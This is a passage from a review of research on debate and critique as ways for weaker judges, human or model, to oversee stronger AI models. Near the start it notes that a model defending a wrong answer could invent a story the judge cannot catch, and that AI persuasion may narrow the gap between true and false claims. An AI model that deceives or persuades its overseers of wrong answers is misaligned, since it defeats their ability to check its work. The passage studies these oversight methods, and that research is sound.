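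These results depend on the verified quotes. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without them, a model defending the wrong answer could invent a different story, and the judge could not find out. The models were also from 2023, and their only advantage over the judge was that they had read the text.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) gives a further reason not to rely on persuasion alone. True claims persuaded people more than false ones did, but by a smaller margin when the persuader was an AI system rather than a person. The paper suggests that this margin may shrink as AI systems become more persuasive, which would fit Khan's results for single advocates.

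Later debate studies have had mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41% to 58%. Among model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that human verdicts in debates still shift with how a side presents its case, whether or not that side is right.

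*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) studied when debate helps a judge who can already see the evidence. A strong model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a second copy of that model, acting as critic, said whether it agreed and why. Neither had to defend a position it thought was wrong. A weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct.

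The judge scored 7 to 16 points higher in three of five pairings of strong and weak models when it heard from a critic as well as from the model that gave the answer. The score averages how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones, and it rose mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two pairings, the critic made no difference.

The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked what it said. In the two pairings without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge checked much less after hearing from the critic. The judge treated the critic's disagreement as testimony, much as the graders who overrode their own findings had treated the expert's note. Neither condition held in these pairings, and there were only two of them, so we can't tell from this study how much each condition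 matters.

Rebuttals added no measurable benefit, and a single critique provided most of the gain. Elasky and colleagues therefore recommend a procedure that takes less computation, in which one model answers, another criticises and the judge decides. Before using it, they would test whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. They tested only problems that a computer can mark, and they leave open whether the approach works when answers are hard to verify.
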